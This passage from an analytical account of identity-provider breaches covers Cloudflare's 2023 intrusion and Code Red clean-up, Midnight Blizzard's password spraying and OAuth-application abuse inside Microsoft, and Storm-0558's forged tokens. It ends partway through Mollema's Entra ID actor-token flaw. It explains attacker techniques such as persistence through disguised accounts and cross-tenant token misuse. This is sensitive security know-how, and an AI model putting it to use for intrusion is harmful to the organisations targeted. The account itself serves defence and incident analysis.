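On November 15 the attackers used two of the stolen credentials together to reach the wiki and the bug tracker. The Moveworks token got them through the gateway that protects the Atlassian server from the internet, and the Smartsheet account then let them log in to the applications behind it. Neither step required a hardware key, because both credentials had been issued for programs to use. The next day they began looking for information about how Cloudflare configures and manages its global network.

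On November 16 the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create an Atlassian user that looked like an ordinary employee, and added it to several groups. With this second account, they would still have access if Cloudflare disabled the Smartsheet account.

Cloudflare had defences against this trick, but apparently in Okta rather than in Atlassian's software, where the intruder created this user. Zaman had said in October that the company would automatically suspend any new Okta user whose creation did not match a ticket, but that check would not have detected a user created elsewhere. Even if a company routes all its employees' logins through one identity provider, administrators of some applications may still be able to add accounts directly.

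From November 17 the intruder did little except check that their access still worked. They returned on November 22, the day before Thanksgiving. The Smartsheet account had administrator rights, which let them install remote-control software on the Atlassian server through an add-on to the bug tracker. This gave them a third way in, which did not depend on either account.

From the Atlassian server, the intruder tried to reach a console server in a São Paulo data center that Cloudflare had not yet put into service. Administrators use console servers to manage other equipment. Cloudflare had failed to enforce an access rule that should have blocked the attempt, but the intruder still could not get in. Over the following day, the intruder looked through Cloudflare's source code and archived some of it on the Atlassian server.

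At 15:58 UTC on November 23, the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group. An automated alert about the change reached Cloudflare's security team two minutes later. Staff started investigating at 16:12 and disabled the Smartsheet account at 16:35. They found and disabled the disguised user at 17:23 and blocked the intruder's known IP addresses at 21:31.

The remote-control software was still on the server after Cloudflare disabled the first account. Cloudflare recorded the intruder's last activity 18 hours later, at 10:44 the next morning, and removed the software at 11:59. The intruder's preparations had therefore extended their access by most of a day, though Cloudflare reported no further spread in that time.

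### What the intruder read and copied

The intruder opened a tiny part of what was available, as the figures from Prince and colleagues show:

| Material | Total | Reached by the intruder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug tracker tickets opened | 2,059,357 | 36 | About 0.002% |
| Wiki pages opened | 194,100 | 202 | About 0.1% |
| Code repositories viewed | 11,904 | 120 | About 1% |
| Code repositories treated as stolen | 11,904 | 76 | About 0.6% |

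Press accounts disagree about the last row. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the intruder had copied the 76 repositories out of Cloudflare's systems, while SecurityWeek wrote that the intruder had not. Cloudflare knew that the intruder had bundled the repositories into archives on the Atlassian server, but it could not establish whether the archives had left the server, so it assumed that they had. That was the right working assumption, because the intruder had remote control of the server.

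The low percentages are not very reassuring, since the intruder was choosing carefully. They searched the wiki for terms related to remote access, secrets and tokens. They opened tickets about software vulnerabilities, replacing secrets, bypassing MFA, and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, from which they could have learned what the company had and had not fixed. Nearly all of the 76 repositories concerned backups, global network configuration, remote access, how Cloudflare handles identity, and the tools it uses to set up and run its servers.

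Prince and colleagues concluded that the intruder was studying the network to get deeper into it, and the evidence supports this. Someone looking for customer records or blackmail material would have had little use for documents about backups. Access to a network that serves so many websites would also be far more valuable than either.

Cloudflare searched the code for any passwords and keys that programmers had left in it, and for flaws that an attacker could use later. It was less worried about losing the code, much of which it already publishes. A few of the repositories contained encrypted secrets, which Cloudflare replaced.

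### Why Cloudflare blamed a government

Cloudflare believes that the intruder, whom it described as sophisticated and methodical, worked for a nation state. It based this on discussions with colleagues in industry and government. It named no country and published no evidence that would allow outsiders to test the claim. Its account uses "believe" in one passage about the state's involvement and "likely" in another.

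Nobody else involved has publicly added much. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that CrowdStrike, the security firm Cloudflare hired to investigate, shared the belief. But in its post, Cloudflare credits CrowdStrike only with confirming what the intruder had done and when the activity stopped. CrowdStrike, the FBI and CISA did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2024). The remote-control software does little to identify the intruder, because it is used by many attackers and by testers whom companies hire to attack their own systems.

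The intruder's behaviour fits espionage. They waited almost four weeks, read selectively and went after the network instead of anything they could quickly sell. But a capable criminal group might do the same before a larger attack. The wait could also mean that one group stole the credentials and another used them, which Cloudflare does not discuss in its post. A state attacker is a reasonable guess from the public evidence, and Cloudflare may have better evidence that it cannot share.

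### What held and what failed

Cloudflare found no evidence that the intruder had reached its global network, customer databases, encryption keys or AI models. The intruder had also tried and failed to get into Cloudflare's build and release systems, network configuration and internal monitoring. CrowdStrike did its own assessment and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

Cloudflare attributes this to hardware keys, firewall rules and controls on what each account could reach. The explanation is plausible, though Cloudflare sells some of these tools and so has an interest in crediting them. The Amazon environment had no connection to the main network, so the intruder could not move from one to the other. SecurityWeek credited network separation with keeping the intruder out of Okta and the dashboard as well, but Cloudflare did not say which control had blocked which attempt.

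The weaknesses were mostly in how Cloudflare managed accounts used by software. It had no dependable inventory of them, so four leaked credentials stayed valid. The Smartsheet account also had far broader permissions than an outside collaboration tool normally needs. With narrower permissions, the intruder might still have read tickets but could not have created a user or installed software on the server.

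Cloudflare took much longer to detect the intruder than in October, when it caught them within a day. In October the intruder had acted as an administrator in Okta, where Cloudflare was watching for changes to MFA. In November they used software accounts in Atlassian's applications, and Cloudflare did not notice at the time that they had created the disguised user, added it to groups and installed the remote-control software. A similar change of group membership a week later triggered the alert that ended the intrusion, so Cloudflare could probably have caught the intruder earlier if its alerts had covered more changes of this kind.

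Cloudflare's final response was quick even on a public holiday, with someone investigating within 12 minutes of the alert. Tomé, Bray and colleagues (2024) recorded in *Teamwork for Internet security* that Ranee Bray, Cloudflare's security chief of staff, was sure the intruder had picked Thanksgiving deliberately. That is a common tactic, and the return on November 22 fits it, but the timing helped the intruder little once the alert arrived.

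### Code Red

Cloudflare could not be certain that its logs showed everything, and the intruder might have learned enough from the documents to find another way in. On November 27 it moved much of its technical staff onto a single recovery project called Code Red. The main work included:

- replacing every production credential, more than 5,000 in all
- examining 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion
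- reinstalling the software on every machine in the global network and restarting it
- physically separating the systems used for testing from the rest
- searching tickets and source code for secrets, and deleting every HAR file on the wiki

Cloudflare also sent the equipment in the São Paulo data center back to its manufacturers. They found no sign of tampering, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway.

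Bray described Code Red as a 30-day effort that involved finance, communications and human resources as well as engineers. Each area of work had an owner who could make decisions without waiting for senior managers, and daily reports from CrowdStrike helped the teams decide what to do next. According to the dates in Cloudflare's post, the immediate effort lasted 39 days, until January 5, and some work continued afterward. CrowdStrike finished its investigation on January 31.

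The post does not give the financial cost of the intrusion. In its annual report three weeks later, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Cloudflare, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2024), Cloudflare said it did not believe that past security incidents had materially affected its business. That statement concerns the company's overall finances, so it is compatible with the loss of more than a month of engineering work. Most of that work went into ruling out damage that nobody found, and it would probably have been unnecessary if Cloudflare had deleted four credentials in October.

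Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's security chief, said in KBKast's *Episode 298 Deep Dive* (2025) that the company had also changed its identity provider, in eight weeks during 2024, and now hosted the system itself, mainly to reduce the risk from suppliers. Self-hosting prevents attackers from getting in through an identity vendor's support desk, but Cloudflare must now protect its own token-signing keys, which few companies have the staff to do well. The risk from other suppliers also remains. In August 2025, an intruder copied the text of support cases from Cloudflare's tenant at Salesforce, where it keeps customer records, in a campaign that Cloudflare said had targeted hundreds of companies.

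## Midnight Blizzard's intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email

In late November 2023, an intruder guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that had no MFA, and eventually used the account to reach the email of Microsoft's senior leaders. Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, 2024. Some of the stolen emails contained passwords and other secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft, which put those customers at risk too. The US Department of Veterans Affairs is the only customer that has said publicly that the intruder used a stolen secret to get in, and the intruder had access for one second.

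Microsoft calls the group behind the attack Midnight Blizzard and previously called it Nobelium. Other security companies call it APT29 or Cozy Bear. The US and UK governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. According to Microsoft, the group mainly spies on governments, diplomats, non-governmental organizations and IT suppliers in the US and Europe, and it sometimes breaks into a service provider to reach its customers. The group also carried out the SolarWinds attack of 2020. Microsoft's attribution of the email intrusion has more public support than Cloudflare's attribution, because Microsoft named a known group and CISA repeated the name in a formal order to federal agencies.

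### From a test account to the mailboxes

Microsoft described the intrusion in a short notice on January 19, a technical account on January 25 and an update on March 8. Most of what outsiders know about the intruder's path comes from the technical account.

The attack began with password spraying, which Midnight Blizzard limited to a few accounts to avoid detection. It also sent its traffic through residential proxies, which use the internet connections of ordinary homes, so the attempts came from a large and changing set of addresses shared with legitimate users. Okta had found its intruder in 2023 by searching its logs for a single IP address, but Microsoft warned that such searches were not enough against Midnight Blizzard.

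The intruder guessed the password to an account in a test tenant, which was separate from the corporate tenant that Microsoft's employees use. The account would have been of little use by itself, but the intruder also found and took over an old test OAuth application that had elevated access to the corporate environment.

An application registered in one tenant can hold permissions in another because Entra ID splits each application into two parts. The registration sits in the developer's tenant and holds the application's credentials. Each tenant that approves the application gets a local entry, called a service principal, which carries the permissions granted there. Robbins (2024) points out in *Microsoft Breach* that a credential stored with the registration also works for the service principal in another tenant. Someone who controls the registration in a poorly protected tenant can therefore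 use the application's permissions in a well-protected one.

Microsoft's account gives these steps after the intruder had taken over the old application:

1. The intruder created new OAuth applications.
2. They created a new user in the corporate environment and used it to approve the new applications there.
3. They used the old application to grant the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.
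4. They logged in to Exchange Online as the new applications and collected email.

Stronger MFA on the executives' accounts would have made no difference, because the applications read the mailboxes without logging in as the executives. MFA on the test account probably would have stopped the attack at the start.

Microsoft explains that attackers use OAuth applications to hide their activity and to keep their access after losing the account they started with. This may be why the intruders created new applications when the old one was already powerful. Cloudflare's intruder had created a disguised user for the same purpose a few weeks earlier.

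### How much control the intruder had

Microsoft said that the old application had "elevated access" but did not list its permissions. Andy Robbins, a researcher at the security company SpecterOps, tried to work them out from what the application had done.

Robbins's main evidence is the third step. In Entra ID, only an application with one of a few very high privileges can grant this kind of role to another application. Robbins thinks the old application most likely had one that let it grant any permission to any application, including itself. The other privileges it might have had were roughly as powerful. He concluded that the intruder could read every employee's mailbox and had "complete, unmitigated control of the Microsoft corporate tenant".

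Robbins inferred this from Microsoft's description and from how Entra ID works, since he had no access to the tenant. The inference seems sound if Microsoft described the third step accurately. He was less sure how the intruder took over the application. He interpreted Microsoft's word "compromise" to mean that the intruder added a new credential to it, which several administrator roles would have allowed. He also could not tell whether the intruder registered the new applications in the test tenant or in a tenant of their own, though he thought it made no difference.

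Robbins's conclusion about what the intruder could have done is compatible with Microsoft's account of what the intruder did. Microsoft reported that the intruder opened a very small percentage of mailboxes, and it did not report any use of administrator powers beyond the steps above.

### Whose email the intruder read

In its January 19 notice, Microsoft (2024) said that the mailboxes belonged to members of its senior leadership team and to employees in cybersecurity, legal and other functions. The intruder took some emails and attached documents. Microsoft said that a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts were accessed but did not give a number, which could still be large at a company of its size.

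At first the intruder was looking for information about Midnight Blizzard itself. Microsoft runs one of the larger teams that track state hackers, so a spy agency could read the company's email to learn which of the agency's methods Microsoft had discovered. The intruder at Cloudflare had shown a similar interest by viewing tickets about the response to the Okta breach.

The intruder went undetected for six or seven weeks. Microsoft found the intrusion by reviewing its logs of programs' access to mailboxes and comparing the activity with what it knew about the group. Microsoft had made this kind of log available to more customers in 2023, but many organizations would not have known as much about the attacker.

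Microsoft also filed a notice with the US securities regulator on January 19. It said that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations, and that it had not yet determined whether the incident was likely to affect its finances (Board Cybersecurity, *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident*, 2024).

### The March update

In January, Microsoft had no evidence that Midnight Blizzard had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that in the preceding weeks it had seen the group use information from the stolen emails "to gain, or attempt to gain, unauthorized access", and that the group had got into some source code repositories and internal systems.

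The January statement may still have been correct when Microsoft made it. Microsoft's update described continuing activity, some of which may have happened after January 19, whereas Okta's November 2023 revision corrected a mistake about what an intruder had already taken. Microsoft did not say when the intruders entered the repositories, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change was new activity and how much was a late discovery.

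Microsoft still had no evidence that the intruder had compromised the systems it hosts for customers. It did not repeat its January statement about AI systems, which remains the most recent mention of them in these notices. The omission may not be significant, since the update was short.

Microsoft also reported in the update that some parts of the attack, such as password spraying, had increased as much as tenfold in February from an already large volume in January. This increase is evidence of persistence more than success. Microsoft did not say how many attempts the group had made or whether any had worked, and spraying is easy to expand, especially since attackers began giving the task to AI agents in 2026.

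### Secrets that customers had sent by email

The intrusion endangered other organizations because customers had shared secrets with Microsoft by email, and the intruder was trying to use them. TechCentral.ie's *Federal agencies caught sharing credentials with Microsoft over e-mail* quoted Eric Goldstein, then a senior official at CISA, who declined to say why agencies had shared credentials this way but called it "certainly not a best practice". He noted that people sometimes include a login in a request for technical help or leave one in code they send to fix a problem.

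Okta's customers had exposed session tokens in much the same way when they uploaded HAR files to its support desk, but a password in an old email usually stays useful for much longer than a session token. Secrets are also harder to find in email, because they can appear anywhere in years of messages and attachments.

CISA responded with an emergency directive, a binding order to civilian federal agencies. CISA (2024) published it on April 11, but agencies must have received it earlier because their first progress report was due on April 8. The directive does not cover the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies or national security systems. CISA warned that other organizations might also have been affected.

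CISA's *ED 24-02* says that the theft of agencies' correspondence with Microsoft "presents a grave and unacceptable risk to agencies". It applies the term "affected agencies" to all those whose correspondence the intruder had stolen, whether or not the emails contained anything useful for breaking in. It required these agencies to:

- find out what was in the stolen correspondence and assess the consequences by April 30
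- act immediately on any password, token or other credential that they knew or suspected the intruder had
- reset credentials in the related applications by April 30, and deactivate applications they no longer used
- check the login records of the exposed accounts for malicious activity

The instruction to deactivate unused applications was sound. Attackers had breached Cloudflare five months earlier with credentials that its staff believed nobody used, and Midnight Blizzard had just used an old test application to get into Microsoft.

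The agencies could not do this work alone, because Microsoft had the evidence. Microsoft agreed to give them metadata (details such as an email's sender and date) for stolen messages that contained secrets. It also agreed to give a national task force, on request, metadata for the rest of the stolen federal correspondence. Goldstein told Cybersecurity Dive that agencies were relying on information from Microsoft to work out whether the intruder had seen their credentials. Customers of a breached vendor often depend on it for evidence, which is uncomfortable when the vendor has an interest in how serious the breach appears.

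### The organizations that Microsoft notified

Axios' *Russian hackers steal agencies' emails as part of Microsoft hack* (2024) reported that Microsoft had told several agencies that the stolen emails might contain login details. According to The Record, Goldstein said CISA was "not aware of any agency production environments" compromised as a result.

In July, Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick (2024) reported in *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up in Russian-backed* that the hackers had found a set of credentials in the stolen emails and used it around January to enter a test environment in the Department of Veterans Affairs' Microsoft cloud account. Microsoft notified the department in March. Goldstein's April statement was accurate because a test environment is not a production environment, but a casual reader might have taken it to mean that nobody had got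 in anywhere.

*Russian hackers infiltrate Veterans Affairs via Microsoft account* (Air Force Times, 2024) quotes the Department of Veterans Affairs' press secretary as saying the hackers were in its test environment "for just one second, presumably to see if the credentials worked". That is plausible, because a program that tests stolen passwords would log in and leave at once. The department found that no patient data had been compromised, and it changed the exposed credentials and its other logins for Microsoft systems. Still, a working login to a test environment is more concerning than such a short visit suggests, because the intruder had reached Microsoft's executives from a test account.

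Gorrivan and colleagues also collected what other organizations had said:

| Organization | What it or Bloomberg reported | Reported entry into its own systems |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Veterans Affairs | One set of credentials in the stolen emails | Test environment, for one second |
| US Agency for Global Media | Possible theft of some data, none of it sensitive security or personal data | None |
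| Peace Corps | A vulnerability that its staff dealt with after Microsoft's notice | None |
| More than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities | Exposure through the Microsoft breach | None |

The table is probably incomplete, because Microsoft declined to name the customers involved and organizations have little reason to disclose that they were affected. Microsoft also notified any customer that had corresponded with one of the accounts the intruder accessed, so receiving a notice is little indication of how much danger a customer faced. The stolen emails may have contained only routine messages for some customers and working passwords for others.

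### Hewlett Packard Enterprise

On January 24, 2024, five days after Microsoft's first notice, the technology company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) disclosed that Midnight Blizzard had broken into the company's cloud email. The timing made the two cases look connected, and HPE's mailboxes ran on Microsoft software.

HPE said in a filing with the securities regulator that the intruder had been taking data from a small percentage of its mailboxes since May 2023, six months before the password spraying that opened Microsoft's test account. HPE learned of this on December 12, a month before Microsoft detected the intrusion into its own systems. HPE believed the theft was related to an earlier one, also from May, in which the group had taken a limited number of files from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product. HPE had investigated that earlier theft in June and taken steps to remove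 the intruder.

Bajak (2024), in *HP Enterprise admits suspected state-backed Russian hackers broke into its email system*, mistakenly reported that HPE learned of its breach on January 12, the day Microsoft detected its own. The error strengthened the impression that the two breaches were linked. HPE's spokesman would not say who had told the company about the breach. He also said HPE could not determine whether the breaches were related because it did not have the details of Microsoft's.

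HPE later traced the theft to a compromised account, according to SC Media's *HPE employees alerted of Midnight Blizzard hack*. In early 2025, HPE notified more than a dozen employees that the intruder had taken personal data such as Social Security and credit card numbers. Neither detail connects the theft to Microsoft's corporate tenant.

No one has shown a link between the Microsoft and HPE breaches beyond the attacker and the email product. Secrets stolen from Microsoft in the winter can't explain how the group entered HPE the previous spring. The same spies most likely targeted the two companies separately, which fits Microsoft's statement in January 2024 that the group had been targeting other organizations. HPE should not be counted as a customer breached through Microsoft.

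### How far this was a breach of an identity vendor

Microsoft said that the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products or services, and what is known of the intruder's path supports this. The intruder guessed a password and then misused functions that Entra ID provides for legitimate administrators and software. No public account reports a breach of the service that checks customers' logins. Microsoft also uses Entra ID internally, and it had left a test account without MFA and an old application with far too much access. The intruder got in much as they might have got into any other customer's tenant.

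Even the control that Robbins describes extended only to the tenant for Microsoft's employees. A token-signing key would have been far more dangerous to customers, as other intruders showed earlier in 2023 by using one stolen from Microsoft. Microsoft has not reported that Midnight Blizzard obtained such a key.

Microsoft was also at fault as the vendor, not only as a careless customer. Robbins showed that its administration website made such applications hard to find. As of February 2024, the site's normal pages did not show which powerful permission an application held or which outside tenant it came from. If Microsoft's own staff overlooked an application like this, other customers probably had too. Some outside applications also need these privileges to work, including Okta's, according to Robbins. An organization that uses two identity vendors may therefore have given one of them extensive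 control over its tenant at the other.

The harm to other organizations came through email, which has no special connection to identity. An intruder in any large supplier's mailboxes might find customers' passwords. This is worse at an identity vendor because so many organizations use it and write to it when their logins fail. The stolen source code adds a less direct risk, since an attacker can study it for flaws in products that customers rely on.

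The number of victims also depends heavily on whether one counts stolen data or only systems entered. The intruder stole correspondence from an unknown but substantial number of customers and may have stolen working secrets from several federal agencies. Only one customer's systems are publicly known to have been entered, compared with five tenants hijacked after Okta's 2023 breach. The true number of Microsoft customers whose systems were entered may be higher, because a login with a valid password can look normal and customers had to work out for themselves whether one was malicious.

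### What Microsoft has cleaned up since

Microsoft acknowledged that it had not applied its improved rules to its older systems. It said that if the same team set up the test tenant today, company policy would require MFA and other protections. In January 2024 it promised to apply its current standards to old systems immediately, even where this disrupted its business.

The work became part of the Secure Future Initiative, a security program that Microsoft had launched in November 2023, the month the attack began. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push* reported the first large results in September 2024, and Microsoft has published several updates since:

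| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unused tenants removed | 5.75 million (September 2024) | About 6.9 million (November 2025) |
| Unused applications removed | 730,000 (September 2024) | 1.4 million (July 2026) |
| Phishing-resistant MFA within Microsoft | 92% of employee productivity accounts (April 2025) | 99.97% of user/device pairs (July 2026) |
| Credentials kept from working across boundaries, such as between tenants | About 94% (April 2025) | 98.7% (July 2026) |

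The July figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). The tenant total is the 6.3 million in *Securing our future* (2025) plus the 560,000 that Microsoft reported removing in November 2025.

Microsoft had let millions of unused tenants accumulate, and it can't have been watching them all closely. It now uses automated software to manage the lifecycle of every Entra ID application in its production environment, which should make it harder for an old application to keep its permissions unnoticed. Microsoft has also created a separate group of tenants for testing, development and demonstrations, with strict access controls.

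The last row of the table is the most relevant to this attack, because the intruder moved from the test tenant to the corporate one with a credential that worked in both. Microsoft gives no total, so the remaining 1.3% could still be a lot of credentials, and the intruder needed only one in 2023. A related program to reduce applications' high privileges was 78% complete in November 2025.

The MFA figures are encouraging but harder to compare, because Microsoft changed what it was counting. The 2025 figure covered accounts that employees use for their daily work, so it could have reached 100% while a forgotten test account still had no MFA. The newer figure counts combinations of users and devices, and neither figure measures whether applications are protected.

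Microsoft also requires its customers to use MFA. Cyber Magazine's *Microsoft's Progress on Its Secure Future Initiative* (2026) says the requirement began in October 2024 for three of Microsoft's main administration websites, and Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) says MFA is now mandatory for all users of Azure, its cloud service. This may protect more organizations than the internal clean-up because it doesn't depend on each customer changing a setting, but it would not stop an intruder who already controlled an application with access to mailboxes.

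All these figures come from Microsoft, which does not describe the program as finished. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as close and twelve as having made significant progress. The previous report had 28 objectives. Microsoft also reports that it deals with about 99.5% of the sensitive data it detects in code and configuration files, but that figure excludes passwords that customers send it by email.

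## Forged logins: the stolen Microsoft signing key and the 2025 Entra ID flaw

A Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft token-signing key to forge logins and enter mailboxes at 22 organizations, including those of US officials. This was six months before Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft's email by guessing a password. In September 2025, *One Token to rule them all*, by the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema, described a flaw in Entra ID that could have given an attacker control of nearly every tenant without a stolen key. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and no one is known to have used it against a customer.

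### Why a forged login is harder to stop

The intruder at Okta's support desk could enter a customer's tenant only if the customer's administrator had uploaded a file containing a live session token. Someone who can forge login tokens (the signed statements that applications accept as proof of a login) needs nothing from the customer and bypasses both its MFA and its login records. The only evidence may be the application's own record of what the intruder did after getting in.

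A stolen signing key exposes every tenant that trusts it, and large cloud providers guard against this in different ways. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, compared their practices in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It found that Microsoft used a single key to sign tokens for all consumer accounts. Amazon gives each customer's users their own keys and derives narrow signing keys from them, so that each signature authorizes one specific action. Oracle requires each tenant to sign its requests with its own pair of keys. Where possible, Google records every credential it issues in a database, so it can reject one that it never issued.

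Google's method can catch a forged token even if its signature is valid, but the Board noted that it does not work for outside applications that rely on a cloud provider's login. Those applications have to rely on the token's signature and contents. A company that uses Entra ID to log in to fifty outside applications therefore depends on Microsoft to keep the key secret and on each application to check tokens properly.

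### A seven-year-old key

Microsoft runs one login system for consumers, such as Hotmail users, and another, Entra ID, for organizations. The key Storm-0558 used belonged to the consumer system. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed retiring it after running into difficulties while strengthening the consumer key systems.

Microsoft had automated key replacement in the business system, but staff still replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. After a major cloud outage in 2021 linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no alert for aging active keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

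Even then, the key should have given access only to consumer mailboxes. At customers' request, Microsoft had created a single place where applications could find the current public keys of its consumer and business systems, but it did not adequately update the software that it and its partners used to check tokens. As a result, some applications, including Exchange Online, could not distinguish a consumer key from a business key. With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could access essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

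Microsoft does not know when the group discovered the fault. It suspects trial and error.

### Whose email the group read

Storm-0558 broke into accounts at 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts connected with them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* mentions 25 organizations, a figure that apparently comes from Microsoft's 2023 statements. The Cyber Safety Review Board's figure of 22 is later and is based on evidence Microsoft gave to its inquiry.

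The victims included the US State and Commerce Departments, three think tanks, four foreign government bodies and four educational institutions. The group opened the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon, among others. At least 391 of the personal accounts were in the United States.

The State Department eventually found 13 compromised accounts, and the group downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails. Some of the accounts belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that June. The amount taken elsewhere is less clear. In the UK, for example, the group copied an unknown number of emails from several organizations.

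These numbers are small for a key that could open almost any mailbox. Microsoft believes the group chose its targets carefully to avoid detection, and the Board thinks the group also prioritized valuable and urgent information. Both explanations fit the group's interest in the Beijing trip.

The count may be incomplete, however. Microsoft dated the first access to May 15, 2023, about a month before the State Department alerted the company. Its standard logs went back only 30 days, so records of any earlier break-ins may not have survived.

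The key could also have opened other applications, including some from outside Microsoft, if they accepted consumer accounts or checked tokens poorly. The security company Wiz concluded in July 2023 that the danger went far beyond what Microsoft had first reported. Microsoft told the Board it was confident, from its logs and its tracking of the group, that Storm-0558 had used the key only against Exchange Online. Both can be right, because Wiz was assessing which applications the key could have opened, not which ones the group entered.

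### An alert called Big Yellow Taxi

On June 15, 2023, the State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to the department's email. The next day, a detection rule they had written, called Big Yellow Taxi, produced several alerts. The rule used a log of when people or programs opened items in a mailbox. Staff had worked out which applications normally accessed the department's mail, and the rule flagged departures from that pattern. It had produced false alarms before, and these could have been false alarms too, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

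Microsoft provided this log only with its premium licences, which few if any other victims had. The log is also very large and few organizations analysed it in detail, so buying the licence would not have been enough. The State Department had three years' experience looking for odd access to mailboxes.

CISA later reproduced the group's method, except for the forgery, and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in this log. So an intruder with a forged login left a trace once they started reading mail, but most customers could not see it.

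Microsoft initially assumed that the group had compromised devices or stolen credentials. Acting on Microsoft's early advice, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices in case they had leaked session tokens. Microsoft did not realize until June 26 that its identity system had never issued the tokens. The Board's report says that Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, but does not explain how this came before the discovery.

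Invalidating the key also helped the investigators, because any further use of it had to be malicious. The group soon turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which strongly suggests that its forged tokens had stopped working.

Other victims had more trouble finding out what had happened. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that the group had taken data two days earlier, but logs later showed access from June 6. Microsoft could turn on the fuller log for Commerce from then on, but it had no earlier entries to provide because the department had not held the required licence.

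Some individuals mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Bacon received an email prompting a password change, thought it looked fraudulent, and changed the password without using the link. A new password would not have stopped an attacker using a forged token. The FBI eventually arranged to notify every account owner it could identify.

### How the group got the key

Microsoft drew up 46 theories about how the key was stolen, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer that could break its cryptography. On September 6, 2023, it published an apparent explanation. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021, producing a snapshot of its memory called a crash dump. According to Microsoft, the dump wrongly contained the key, and staff moved the dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network. Storm-0558 had compromised the account of an engineer with access to that environment.

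Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence for a crucial part of this explanation, because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November 2023 but did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions. Meanwhile, SecurityWeek reported the group's use of the crash dump as fact in an article on Microsoft's new security plans.

Storm-0558 did break into Microsoft's network in 2021, at some point between April and August. Microsoft had bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, in 2020, and believes the group had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's computer. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group copied an authentication token and used it to enter the network as the engineer.

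Microsoft connects this intrusion to the key mainly because it is the only other Storm-0558 breach of its network that the company knows of. The group also looked for documents about identity systems during the intrusion, which makes the connection plausible. But Microsoft has no direct evidence of it. Even in April 2025, Charlie Bell, then head of security at Microsoft, referred to the attack methods "that we suspect the actor used", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025).

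A company that does not know how a thief got its key cannot be sure that it has fixed the weakness, or that the thief took nothing else. In the summer of 2023, Microsoft replaced its other consumer and business signing keys. This should have made any other stolen keys useless, but it could not reveal how the thief got the first one.

### The Board's criticism and Microsoft's reply

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It identified several ways Microsoft could have prevented or limited the attack. The key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had retired it, or even had an alert for old keys. The group could not have opened the State Department's mail if Exchange Online had rejected consumer keys. Microsoft might also have caught the forgeries itself if it had checked for tokens that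 differed from those its own systems produce.

At least one major cloud provider already used each of the technical protections that the Board recommended. Google had redesigned its identity system after Operation Aurora, a 2009 espionage campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google's analysts have linked that campaign to Storm-0558. Microsoft therefore had good reason to expect an attack on its signing keys.

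The technical findings are hard to dispute, since Microsoft supplied many of the facts. It is more a matter of judgement whether they show a poor culture throughout the company or mainly the neglect of an old consumer system. But Microsoft stopped replacing keys to avoid another outage and left the old ones in place for two years, which suggests it prioritized keeping services running over security.

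Microsoft cooperated fully with the review but disagreed with the Board about the crash-dump post, saying its errors were "not material". When the Board asked about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. Microsoft eventually corrected the post, but its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave the secure signing system and that the group had reached the key through the engineer's account.

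The Board rightly rejected the claim that the errors were not material. Customers were using the post to judge their own risk, and a customer who thinks the vendor has found the cause has less reason to keep looking for intruders. Still, one Board member, Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited Microsoft with a significant effort to clear up outdated technology and improve its basic security.

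### The flaw that Mollema found

In July 2025, while preparing conference talks, Mollema changed a test token to name a different tenant and sent it to Microsoft. He expected Microsoft to reject it, but he received an error that the user did not exist in the other tenant, which implied that Microsoft had accepted the token. He tried again with a user who did exist there and received the tenant's data.

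The token was an actor token, an undocumented type that Microsoft's services use to communicate with one another on a user's behalf, as Exchange does with SharePoint. Entra ID signs the actor token, and the service places it inside a second, unsigned token that names the user. For the next 24 hours, anyone who holds the actor token can therefore write a new outer token for any user in the tenant without contacting Entra ID again.

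That was already risky within one tenant. Azure AD Graph, an old interface that software uses to read and change a tenant's users, groups and settings, made it far worse because it didn't check that the actor token came from the tenant named in the outer token. An attacker could have set up their own tenant, obtained a genuine actor token there, and used it to act as an administrator in someone else's. They would also have needed an internal number for one of the victim's users, but Mollema found several ways to get one.

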